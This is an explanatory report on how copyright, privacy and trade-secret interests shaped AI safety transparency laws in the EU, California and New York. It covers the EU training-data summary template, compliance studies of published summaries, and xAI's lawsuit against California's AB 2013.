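# How Copyright, Privacy and Trade-Secret Interests Change AI Safety Transparency Rules

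## What do AI safety transparency rules require, and who else has a stake in them?

AI safety transparency rules are laws that require developers of AI models to publish information about their models' risks, tests, safeguards and incidents, report it, or let others inspect it. One reason for them is that a developer knows far more about its own model than anyone outside the company. After Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, he commissioned a group of experts to advise on a replacement. The group pointed to the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the comparison when explaining why the next bill relied on disclosure.

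Such duties also affect people whose main concern isn't safety. A novelist may want to know whether a company copied her books to train a model, a chatbot user may want his conversations kept out of an official file, and a company will want to hide its methods from competitors. Copyright, privacy and commercial secrecy are adjacent interests, meaning legitimate interests that are distinct from preventing harm from AI but affect what a disclosure rule requires.

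### The main laws

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include large language models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation, except for free and open-source models that don't carry "systemic risk", the Act's label for the most capable models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to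 the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

California has two relevant statutes. AB 2013, which became law in September 2024, has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data since 1 January 2026. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and also took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers frontier developers, those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes heavier duties on "large" ones, whose annual revenues exceed $500 million.

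New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows SB 53. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Five channels of disclosure

These laws move information through five channels: public documents, confidential reports to a regulator, incident reports, auditor access and whistleblowing. The channels have different readers, and objections based on secrecy or privacy are stronger for some channels than for others.

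Under the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer in California must publish a safety framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and secures its model weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anyone can read these documents, including competitors. Researchers and journalists can use them to compare companies. The state's attorney general can use them too, because a large developer that departs from its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact some of what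 they publish, including trade secrets.

Confidential reports give regulators information that the public cannot see. California's large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The Assembly committee thought this important because the worst risks may emerge well before a company releases a model, and public transparency reports cover only released models. In the EU, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request a provider's technical documentation, including its testing process and evaluation results. Unless the open-source exemption applies, Article 53 also requires providers to give companies that build products on a general-purpose model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.

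Speed matters more than polish in incident reports. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours after they have reason to believe one has occurred. Both states require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Both statutes define critical safety incidents narrowly. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Regulators use the reports to respond to incidents and spot patterns. The public gets anonymised totals, published yearly from 2027 in California and from 2028 under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

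Auditor access is the only channel in which an outsider tests the model directly instead of reading the developer's account of it. The EU goes furthest in providing for this access. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. California requires large developers to describe how they use third-party assessors, but does not require them to give any assessor access.

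Whistleblowing is a check on the other channels, since an employee may know what a report left out. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a substantial danger or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Contractors lost that protection in late amendments, and the Assembly committee noted that outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find its flaws) therefore have none under the bill. The AI Office runs its own reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The legal scholar Sonia Katyal argued in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that proprietary algorithms resist scrutiny, that courts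 too often deny defendants the source code behind evidence used to convict them, and that whistleblower protection could offset some of that secrecy.

### Trade secrets, copyright and personal data

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Trade secrets are not registered, so a regulator usually learns of one when a company objects to disclosure. Training data is the standard example. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in its analysis *AB 2013* (2024), called it "the veritable secret sauce for AI systems". AB 2013 nevertheless requires a developer to name the sources or owners of its datasets. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that this could expose business strategy to rivals.

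Copyright gives the creator of an original work, or whoever has acquired the rights, control over copying it. Training a model usually involves copying many works. EU law permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material, but lets rightsholders opt out. Providers must therefore have a policy to identify and respect these opt-outs, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on GPAI providers*. If a newspaper has opted out and a provider's published summary lists the newspaper's website among its sources, the newspaper could use the summary as evidence in a legal claim. This possibility gives the provider a reason to keep its summary vague and the newspaper a reason to demand detail, whether or not the detail would help anyone judge the model's safety.

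EU law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. California's definition also covers information that someone could reasonably link to a particular household. A disclosure can expose such information by accident. The June 2024 draft of AB 2013 would have made developers define each category of data in their datasets and give "sample values". A sample drawn from scraped web pages or customer records might be a real person's address. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires developers to disclose only the types of labels for labeled data and the general characteristics of unlabeled data.

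### What an adjacent interest can do to a rule

Pressure from other interests can narrow a transparency rule by reducing what must be disclosed, which companies must disclose it, or who can read it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments of models in internal use. The final version instead has developers send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services and exempts those summaries from the state's public records law.

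A duty can also be redirected, meaning that it survives but its purpose shifts. The EU's public summary of training content could in principle help a safety researcher look for hazardous material in a model's training data. The Commission's *General FAQ* instead emphasizes that rightsholders can use the summary to see what types of content a provider used and judge how far the provider respected the conditions for lawful data mining.

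A dispute over one clause can delay a whole bill, and a lawsuit can suspend a statute before anyone complies with it. Sometimes legislators remove a duty before a bill passes. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the enacted law has no audit requirement.

Copyright and privacy interests can also strengthen disclosure rules. The registered supporters of AB 2013 included the Concept Art Association and Oakland Privacy, and the California Labor Federation argued that people should be able to learn whether developers had trained AI on their personal information. The law requires developers to state whether their datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, and both requirements survived the final rounds of amendment intact. It also requires disclosures about data sources and cleaning, which a safety researcher might want too. The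 list of supporters doesn't show who proposed any requirement, but it does show that some of the bill's allies had their own reasons to want one included.

### Why small groups often prevail

Political scientists have a standard explanation for why organised groups with concentrated stakes often outweigh a diffuse public interest. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have much to gain or lose organises more readily than a large group whose members each have little at stake, because most people in the large group can leave the work to others. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil applied similar reasoning to disclosure laws in *Full Disclosure* (2007). The burdens of disclosure fall on a few identifiable companies while the benefits are spread thinly over many users, so such laws tend to weaken unless organised users defend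 them. The same logic can favour disclosure when rightsholders have the concentrated stake.

The fight over SB 53 fits this account only in part. More than fifty organisations, including unions, parents' groups and AI safety charities, registered support, while nine opposed the bill outright or unless amended. The public interest was organised, and the legislature passed the bill. But the Assembly committee listed thirteen ways legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Opponents also had a recent precedent in the governor's veto of the previous bill.

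### Testing a claim of influence

A company's objection to a clause that was later removed does not prove that the objection caused the removal. To test whether it did, a researcher can compare successive drafts to see exactly what changed, read submissions from interested groups to see who asked for the change, and check committee reports or governors' memoranda for the official reason. The researcher also needs to consider what else could explain the new wording.

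SB 53's treatment of internal-use assessments does fairly well on this test. The drafts differ, and a legislative committee attributed the change to opposition. It is less clear which concern persuaded the legislators. A joint letter from three trade associations raised trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security in the same passage. The letter also responded to the amended bill, so it is better evidence of what the associations still wanted than of what had persuaded anyone. When the legislature justified keeping the reports out of public records, it cited threats to public safety and to the handling of incidents, but did not mention trade secrets. The record therefore supports the claim that industry opposition narrowed this duty much better than the claim that trade secrecy did.

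There is less evidence about why "sample values" were removed from AB 2013. Privacy, commercial secrecy or the cost of compliance would each explain the removal. The objections that the Senate committee reprinted in June 2024 concern the bill's scope, its burden and the exposure of business information, and none mentions sample values. Some requests in those objections failed outright. Chamber of Progress complained that the words "but not be limited to" left the list of disclosures open-ended, and the words are still in the law. An industry coalition wanted the bill confined to high-risk systems. The legislature instead confined it to generative AI, which addressed the coalition's complaint about simple prediction models without adopting its remedy.

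New York's official reason for rewriting its frontier AI bill was unrelated to secrecy. The legislature's 2025 bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the rewritten act lowered these to $1 million and $3 million. Governor Hochul's stated objection was that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought the act into line with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies may well have lobbied for lower penalties, but a governor's wish for two large states to have matching rules would have led to much the same text.

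Developers complicate the test because they have both safety and commercial interests. Saying that a party has "no safety stake" in a dispute describes its motive for a particular demand, and the same party may care about safety elsewhere. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported SB 53 on the basis that companies might otherwise feel pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and would create a level playing field, which is a commercial advantage as well as a safeguard. The trade associations that wanted stronger protection for secrets also made a safety argument for wider coverage in the same letter, complaining that the bill's revenue threshold would miss dangerous models from small companies. A single decision can also have both motives. When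 OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe how it had built the training dataset, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

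## How did the EU's training-data summary come to serve copyright more than safety?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product-safety law built around checks on high-risk uses, such as medical devices and recruitment software. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, a gap that became hard to ignore after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In March 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 without describing its training data. Three months later, the European Parliament adopted amendments to the bill. Under one of them, Article 28b(4)(c), developers of generative models would have to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of how they used training data protected by copyright.

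Today's training-data summary developed from that clause, so it began as a copyright rule inside a product-safety law. The clause did not cover material whose copyright had expired, however dangerous, and it treated a copyrighted poem the same as a copyrighted manual on explosives.

Parliament's text would also have served readers with broader interests by requiring developers to register their models in a public EU database and describe their data sources there, along with the models' capabilities, foreseeable risks and test results. The final Act has no such register entry for general-purpose models. Instead, Annex XI requires providers to record in their confidential technical documentation how they obtained, selected and filtered their data. The copyright clause grew into the Act's main public source of information about training data. Copyright mainly set the purpose of a disclosure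 that safety researchers might also have used, rather than weakening an existing safety duty.

### A broader duty with the same purpose

The final wording, Article 53(1)(d), requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary "about the content used for training", whether or not copyright protects that content. This includes open-source developers, even though the Act exempts them from some other paperwork. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described the new law as "prying open one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets".

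One practical explanation for the broader wording is that a developer with trillions of words of text cannot easily separate protected text from the rest, because copyright arises automatically and no complete register exists. Covering all the text avoids this problem. However, the negotiators met behind closed doors and did not explain the change.

The summary's purpose had changed less than its scope. Under Recital 107, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts and regulators read the Act, the summary is supposed to help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" enforce their rights under EU law. Copyright holders are the only group it names. Under the recital, the AI Office should also take account of trade secrets, and the summary should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed". A provider should list its main data collections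 and describe the others in narrative form.

The European Commission later read the recital more broadly. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives five reasons for disclosure, with copyright first. The others are data protection and consumer rights, data-diversity checks by companies that build on a model, scientific research, and fair competition. Under research, the notice mentions evaluating "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used", so safety researchers are among the intended readers. The form that providers had to fill in would determine what those researchers learned.

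### From the January draft to the July template

The Act left the summary's level of detail to a template from the AI Office. In *How to train your GPAI model*, the law firm Slaughter and May called the AI Office's first proposals "another key battleground" in the dispute between developers and rightsholders. Consistent with that description, the European AI Office (2025) presented its draft to the working group on copyright-related rules on 17 January 2025 and invited its written comments. This was one of several groups then helping to write a code of practice for general-purpose models, and others were dealing with the risks of the most capable models.

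The Commission published the final template on 24 July 2025. The table compares the two versions. "Modality" means a type of data, such as text, images or video.

| Item | Draft, January 2025 | Template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total training data | Size in tokens or bytes, images, or minutes | One of three broad ranges for each modality |
| Size of each kind of source | Required for every kind, by modality | Not required |
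| Public datasets to name | Those above 5% of the data in the category | Those above 3% of the public data in the same modality |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Size by modality | Yes or no, and the modalities |
| Other private datasets | Size and number, with the largest identified | Names only if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Top 10% of domains for each modality | Top 10% of domains by size, "in a representative manner" across modalities |
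| Scraped websites, small firms | Top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, unless the model has systemic risk | The same limit, with no exception for systemic risk |
| Opt-outs from data mining | Measures during and after collection | Measures before and during collection |
| Filtering | What the provider considers "unwanted content", and how it removes it | How the provider removes illegal content |

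The new size ranges are very wide. For text, a provider chooses between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. (A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) The largest dataset in the middle range could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Maynard, who compiles the published summaries into a dataset, compared eleven of them and found that none used the lowest range. xAI's Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were in the top range, as was an open model with only three billion parameters.

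The change to the list of websites could hide whole categories of source. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso of the digital-rights organisation Open Future gives the example of a model trained mostly on text, with smaller amounts of images and video. Separate lists would reveal the main sources of each. A single list ranked by size could consist almost entirely of text sites, leaving out the sources of the model's visual abilities. The template also gives no rule for comparing the size of an article with that of a video, so a provider can choose the measure that reveals least.

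The most important change for safety was from "unwanted" to "illegal" content. Some developers remove papers on dangerous pathogens from their training data so that the model never learns from them. The January draft would have required providers to describe material they excluded for this reason. The final template does not cover most such papers because they are legal. It covers content that breaks EU law, in particular child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. Its instructions also exclude "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", so a provider that added thousands of hacking exercises to make a model better at cyberattacks would not have to explain that choice in the section on data processing.

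The exception for small firms also had a safety function, because it was the only point in the AI Office's presentation where a model's systemic risk affected how much its provider had to disclose. A start-up with a highly capable model would have had to provide the same lists of domains as a large company. Under the final template, it doesn't have to list more than 1,000 domains.

Some changes expanded what providers must disclose. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 percent raised the maximum number of public datasets that a provider may have to name in each modality from 19 to 33. The Commission also barred providers from splitting a dataset to keep it below the threshold. Providers must now give some information about unreleased models that they used to generate training data, as well as naming those on the market. Rightsholders, however, lost the question about removing opted-out works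 after collection, along with most of the information about licensed data.

### Who wanted what, and the Commission's reasons

About 430 organisations and individuals answered a consultation in 2024. According to the European AI Office, industry opposed disclosing individual works or web addresses, specific ways of processing data, and the precise composition of datasets, and wanted trade secrecy to be interpreted broadly. Rightsholders and non-governmental organisations, which the AI Office grouped in one column, wanted a work-by-work account of all training data. They argued that trade secrecy should not allow companies to withhold essential information. They also asked for "data-cleaning standards" for synthetic (AI-generated) data.

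That summary does not mention anyone asking about data that might give a model dangerous abilities. The only security argument it records came from industry, which warned that too much detail could create vulnerabilities. Safety researchers may have raised the subject in individual responses, but it was not among the positions the AI Office said it had to balance.

Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, proposed the most developed alternative. Their blueprint called for precise dataset sizes, more information about licensed data, and a weighted list of the top 5 percent of domains or 100,000 domains, separately for each modality. They also wanted technical accounts of filtering, anonymisation, sampling and annotation. These would have helped a safety evaluator, although Warso's own examples were researchers studying gender bias and people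 wondering what had happened to their social media posts. According to Warso, the AI Office adopted much of the blueprint's structure, including its source categories, coverage of every training stage and list of legitimate interests, but weakened the detailed requirements.

The AI Office summed up its approach as "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". The European Commission explained several of its choices in the final notice. Providers can keep the public summary brief on licensed works because the rightsholders are parties to the contract and already know their work is being used. They can name public datasets because these contain no secrets. The exact mix of sources stays confidential because it reveals how a company curates its data and trains its models. Providers must give more specific detail only where people need it to exercise rights protected under EU law.

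This last test favours a copyright owner over a safety evaluator. The owner can point to a right, a possible infringement and a court that could provide a remedy. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model was trained on material about pathogens can appeal to the freedom of scientific research, which the Commission did mention, but it is harder to show that this freedom requires the form to include a particular item. The reasoning about licensed data has the same bias. It makes sense for a publisher checking on its own books, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the licensed material includes a chemical company's laboratory records.

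The evidence that trade secrecy narrowed the summary is fairly strong for dataset sizes. Industry had opposed revealing precise composition. The January draft still asked for sizes, but the July template dropped them, and the Commission cited the protection of confidential information. However, the legislature had already ruled out a "technically detailed" summary, and the Commission also wanted to spare providers unnecessary work. Warso blamed "strong industry lobbying" and may be right, but wrote as a disappointed participant and did not identify who had asked for which change. For the dropped systemic-risk exception, the Commission's only stated concern was to limit the burden on small firms, and it did not explain why that concern should extend to a small firm with one of the most capable models.

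### How a virology corpus stays unnamed

A worked example shows what follows from measuring importance by size. Suppose a provider trains a model on public text datasets totalling 5 trillion tokens. One of them is a collection of virology papers with 2 billion tokens, or roughly 300,000 papers of 5,000 words each. That is 0.04 percent of the total:

2 billion ÷ 5 trillion = 0.0004 = 0.04%

The template requires providers to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3 percent, which here means 150 billion tokens. The virology collection would have to be more than 75 times larger for this rule to apply. The provider must still give a general description of its smaller public datasets, but "scientific and technical content" would cover this one. The January draft, with its 5 percent threshold, wouldn't have required the collection's name either, so trade secrecy didn't remove this information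 from the template. Both versions identify the datasets that supply the most material, which works reasonably well for finding a model's main sources but poorly for finding its most dangerous ones.

The summary's contents depend partly on how the provider obtained the papers. If it bought the collection from a data broker, it needs to name the collection only if the purchase is publicly known. If it licensed the papers from their publishers, it ticks "yes" and "text".

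The template could expose a small but hazardous source only through its list of scraped websites, so it matters whether providers publish their lists. Suppose that the provider's own crawler collected all 5 trillion tokens from 10 million websites, and that one site held the 2 billion tokens of virology papers. The top 10 percent would be 1 million sites. At most 2,500 sites could hold 2 billion tokens each, because together they would account for all 5 trillion. The virology site would therefore have to be on the list, at least for a model trained only on text. A small firm could stop at 1,000 names and might leave it out.

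### What a safety evaluator would want to know

An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon can use information about its training data to help choose which dangerous subjects to test, check whether good test results reflect memorised answers, and assess whether the developer's filters removed what they were meant to remove. The table compares these needs with the final template.

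| Information | Does the template supply it? |
|---|---|
| Date of the latest training data | Yes |
| Main types of content and languages | Yes, in general terms |
| Large public datasets | Yes, above 3% |
| Small datasets on hazardous subjects | No, unless the source is a scraped site large enough to list |
| Amount of data on each subject | No |
| Legal but dangerous material removed, and how well the filter worked | No |
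| Data added to strengthen a particular capability | No |
| Overlap between training data and safety tests | No |
| Other AI models used to generate training data | Yes, by name if on the market; otherwise in general terms |
| Use of customers' conversations | Yes or no, with a description of the products |
| Reasons for choosing or rejecting data | No |

The template covers synthetic data reasonably well, which is somewhat useful for safety because a model trained on another model's output can inherit the other model's faults. But the template omits most of what an evaluator would look for first.

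More detailed lists would not fill every gap. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argued that knowing a dataset's contents reveals little about why a developer included them. Outsiders do not know how the leading companies' crawlers find new pages or in what order they collect them, and earlier research suggests that such methods can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Developers also make many choices as they go along, then document them as if they had followed a plan. Orr was mainly concerned with bias and digital rights, but the argument applies equally to a decision to keep or discard papers on pathogens.

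Some of this information shouldn't be public anyway. A list of the most useful virology datasets would help a malicious reader find them, and a precise description of a filter would show what it misses. The Annex XI documentation is a better place for such details. The AI Office can request that documentation and learn much more than the summary contains. Independent researchers can't, and they have no way of telling whether the AI Office has requested it.

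### The first five summaries

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until August 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later. Google followed with Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral, a French developer, also launched new models. All three companies described their training data briefly in their usual documentation. These descriptions did "not remotely resemble" the detail the template required, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

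Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) carried out the first systematic study of compliance, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They first searched the web, model pages, legal pages and technical reports for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and by January 2026 had found none. A wider search found four summaries, all from smaller organisations, and a "data summary card" for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but did not mention the AI Act.

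These five documents were graded on 242 metrics derived from the template. An evaluator scored each metric 1 if the information was sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, then weighted the score by the metric's importance. A second evaluator checked the results. Metrics for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produced a transparency score, and those for accessibility and comprehension produced a usefulness score. Questions that did not apply to a model did not affect its score.

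| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's document lacked whole sections. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it follows the laws on personal information. The other four documents show that a small team can complete the template properly, which undermines any claim that the task is too hard for a large company. A large company may still be more reluctant to complete it, because a developer that trains on openly available datasets has fewer secrets to protect and probably fewer lawsuits to fear.

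The scores measure how well a developer completed the template, not how much it revealed about its model. Bria AI scored 100 percent for its section on private sources because it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. Since the metrics follow the template's fields, a developer could also get a perfect score without disclosing anything marked "No" in the list of an evaluator's needs above.

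Mozilla paid for *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) and employs Gahntz. Its foundation had also helped write the rival blueprint, so the research came from one side of the argument over the template. The researchers had not tested their metrics with rightsholders or other users. Neither point affects the finding that the leading companies had published nothing. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements. The researchers suspected that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

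### What the large providers have published

The timing of later publications supports that suspicion. By mid-2026, Maynard had found summaries from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Enforcement began on 2 August. Anthropic dated its summary for Claude Opus 5 on 23 July, and on 7 August AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported summaries from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the lab, which is at Trinity College Dublin.

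The count had doubled by December 2026, when AI Accountability Lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI had each published at least one. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary in early August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had since published summaries too. The tracker had no entry for Alibaba or Moonshot, two other leading Chinese developers.

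In a preliminary analysis, the lab could not find summaries for 46 more models that it believed needed one. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Sora 2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and several of IBM's Granite models. This is not a count of violations, because the law may allow one summary to cover related models and some of the missing summaries may exist. The lab had found several others only by accident, on pages separate from the rest of the model's documentation.

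Most of the leading companies' published summaries give little detail, with grades of C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness. Only the French developer Pleias has an A+ for both. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's European release, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 are examples of summaries with middling grades.

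Both companies named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as a source. Neither stated which edition it had used, although new editions appear regularly and the edition determines which pages a model could have been trained on. The template calls for a list of websites, but OpenAI instead described kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". Anthropic did the same, adding that the sites included addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. Neither company named any website that its crawler had visited. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had done so. The virology site in the earlier example, which the template should reveal, would therefore not appear in either summary.

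OpenAI also changed the form by adding an "Other" box to the yes-or-no question of whether it had concluded commercial licences with rightsholders. It ticked that box and explained that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to content.

In July 2025, Warso warned that a provider could technically meet the requirement on illegal content by writing that it had "implemented appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". A year later, Anthropic's entire answer was that it took protective measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". OpenAI listed measures that "may include" keyword rules and automated classifiers, without stating which it had used. It also mentioned several times that it had filtered data for "safety", but did not explain what that meant or what it had removed. According to the AI Accountability Lab, xAI's summary for Grok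 did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, one of the examples in the template.

The summaries have some value. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had generated training data for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic disclosed that it trains on the conversations of users who permit it, may use its own employees' conversations with unreleased models, and had acquired physical texts for training. These answers are more useful to a customer concerned about privacy or an author concerned about scanned books than to a safety evaluator.

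The link to copyright may explain some of the vagueness. Orr argued that copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to be secretive about their data, and found early disclosures under California's AB 2013 similarly broad. Other legal claims could have the same effect. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments. When a company withholds its list of sites to avoid lawsuits, safety researchers can't see it either. This explanation fits the contrast between the large companies and the small open projects, but it is an inference, and commercial rivalry would also encourage companies to withhold details.

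The AI Office must now decide whether such answers satisfy the law. The European Commission asked it to check that providers have filled in the template correctly, but not whether they used any particular work. It could therefore penalise a missing list of websites without deciding a copyright dispute. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, which cites Euractiv, the Office is investigating compliance with the summary duty.

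## Can a company use trade-secret or free-speech claims to defeat a disclosure law?

In the EU, companies argued for secrecy while the Commission was still designing its form, and the final version left out several details they wanted to protect. California's legislature passed its own training-data law, AB 2013, without any exception for trade secrets, so one developer took the argument to court. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. (Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. It is now called SpaceXAI.)

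xAI makes three claims under the US Constitution: that the law takes its property without payment, that it forces the company to speak, and that it is too vague to follow. In March 2026, a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI has appealed, and some of its arguments would apply equally to laws about catastrophic risk.

### What AB 2013 asks for

The law covers anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. It has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models that anyone can download (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It applies to systems released since 1 January 2022.

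Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a legal blog's long extract from Bernal's ruling, lists the twelve topics that the summary must cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
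3. the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are allowed
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets contain material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and for what purpose
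10. the period of collection, and whether it is continuing
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether the system uses synthetic data

AB 2013 is mainly a consumer-information law. The legislature's stated aim was to help Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they use, and none of these topics concerns dangerous capabilities or safety tests. The law matters here because it is the first AI disclosure law to face this kind of challenge, and because a few of the topics overlap with what a safety evaluator would ask.

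The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft in US airspace, and national security, military or defence systems available only to federal bodies. It doesn't define "high-level" and sets no penalty of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expected the attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. Sokhansanj noted in January that the attorney general had issued no guidance on how much detail he wanted.

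Industry won some changes to the bill, but legislators kept the duty to name the sources or owners of datasets. Chamber of Progress had opposed that duty as a threat to business secrets, and xAI revived the objection in its lawsuit.

### Does forced disclosure take a company's property?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. A "per se" taking occurs when the government physically acquires property or, at least in the case of land, removes all of its economic value. Courts judge most other regulations under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), weighing what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, how much the rule costs the owner, and the character of the government's action.

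The Supreme Court applied these ideas to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Federal law required Monsanto to submit health, safety and environmental data before it could sell its pesticides. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Judge Lucy Koh explained how the Court reached different answers for data submitted in three periods.

Before 1972, the law had no provision on disclosure. Monsanto could not reasonably expect its data to stay secret without an express promise, because its industry had long been a matter of public concern. Between 1972 and 1978, the law barred the regulator from publishing anything a company had designated as a trade secret. Publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking, because the government would be breaking that assurance. After 1978, the law allowed the regulator to publish all health, safety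 and environmental data, secret or not, while still protecting other secrets such as manufacturing processes. A company that submitted data under that law had accepted disclosure as a condition of selling its product.

The outcome therefore depended more on what the government had promised than on how valuable the secret was. If a safety law promises developers that their reports will stay secret and a later legislature decides to publish them, the developers may have a claim for compensation that they wouldn't have had without the promise.

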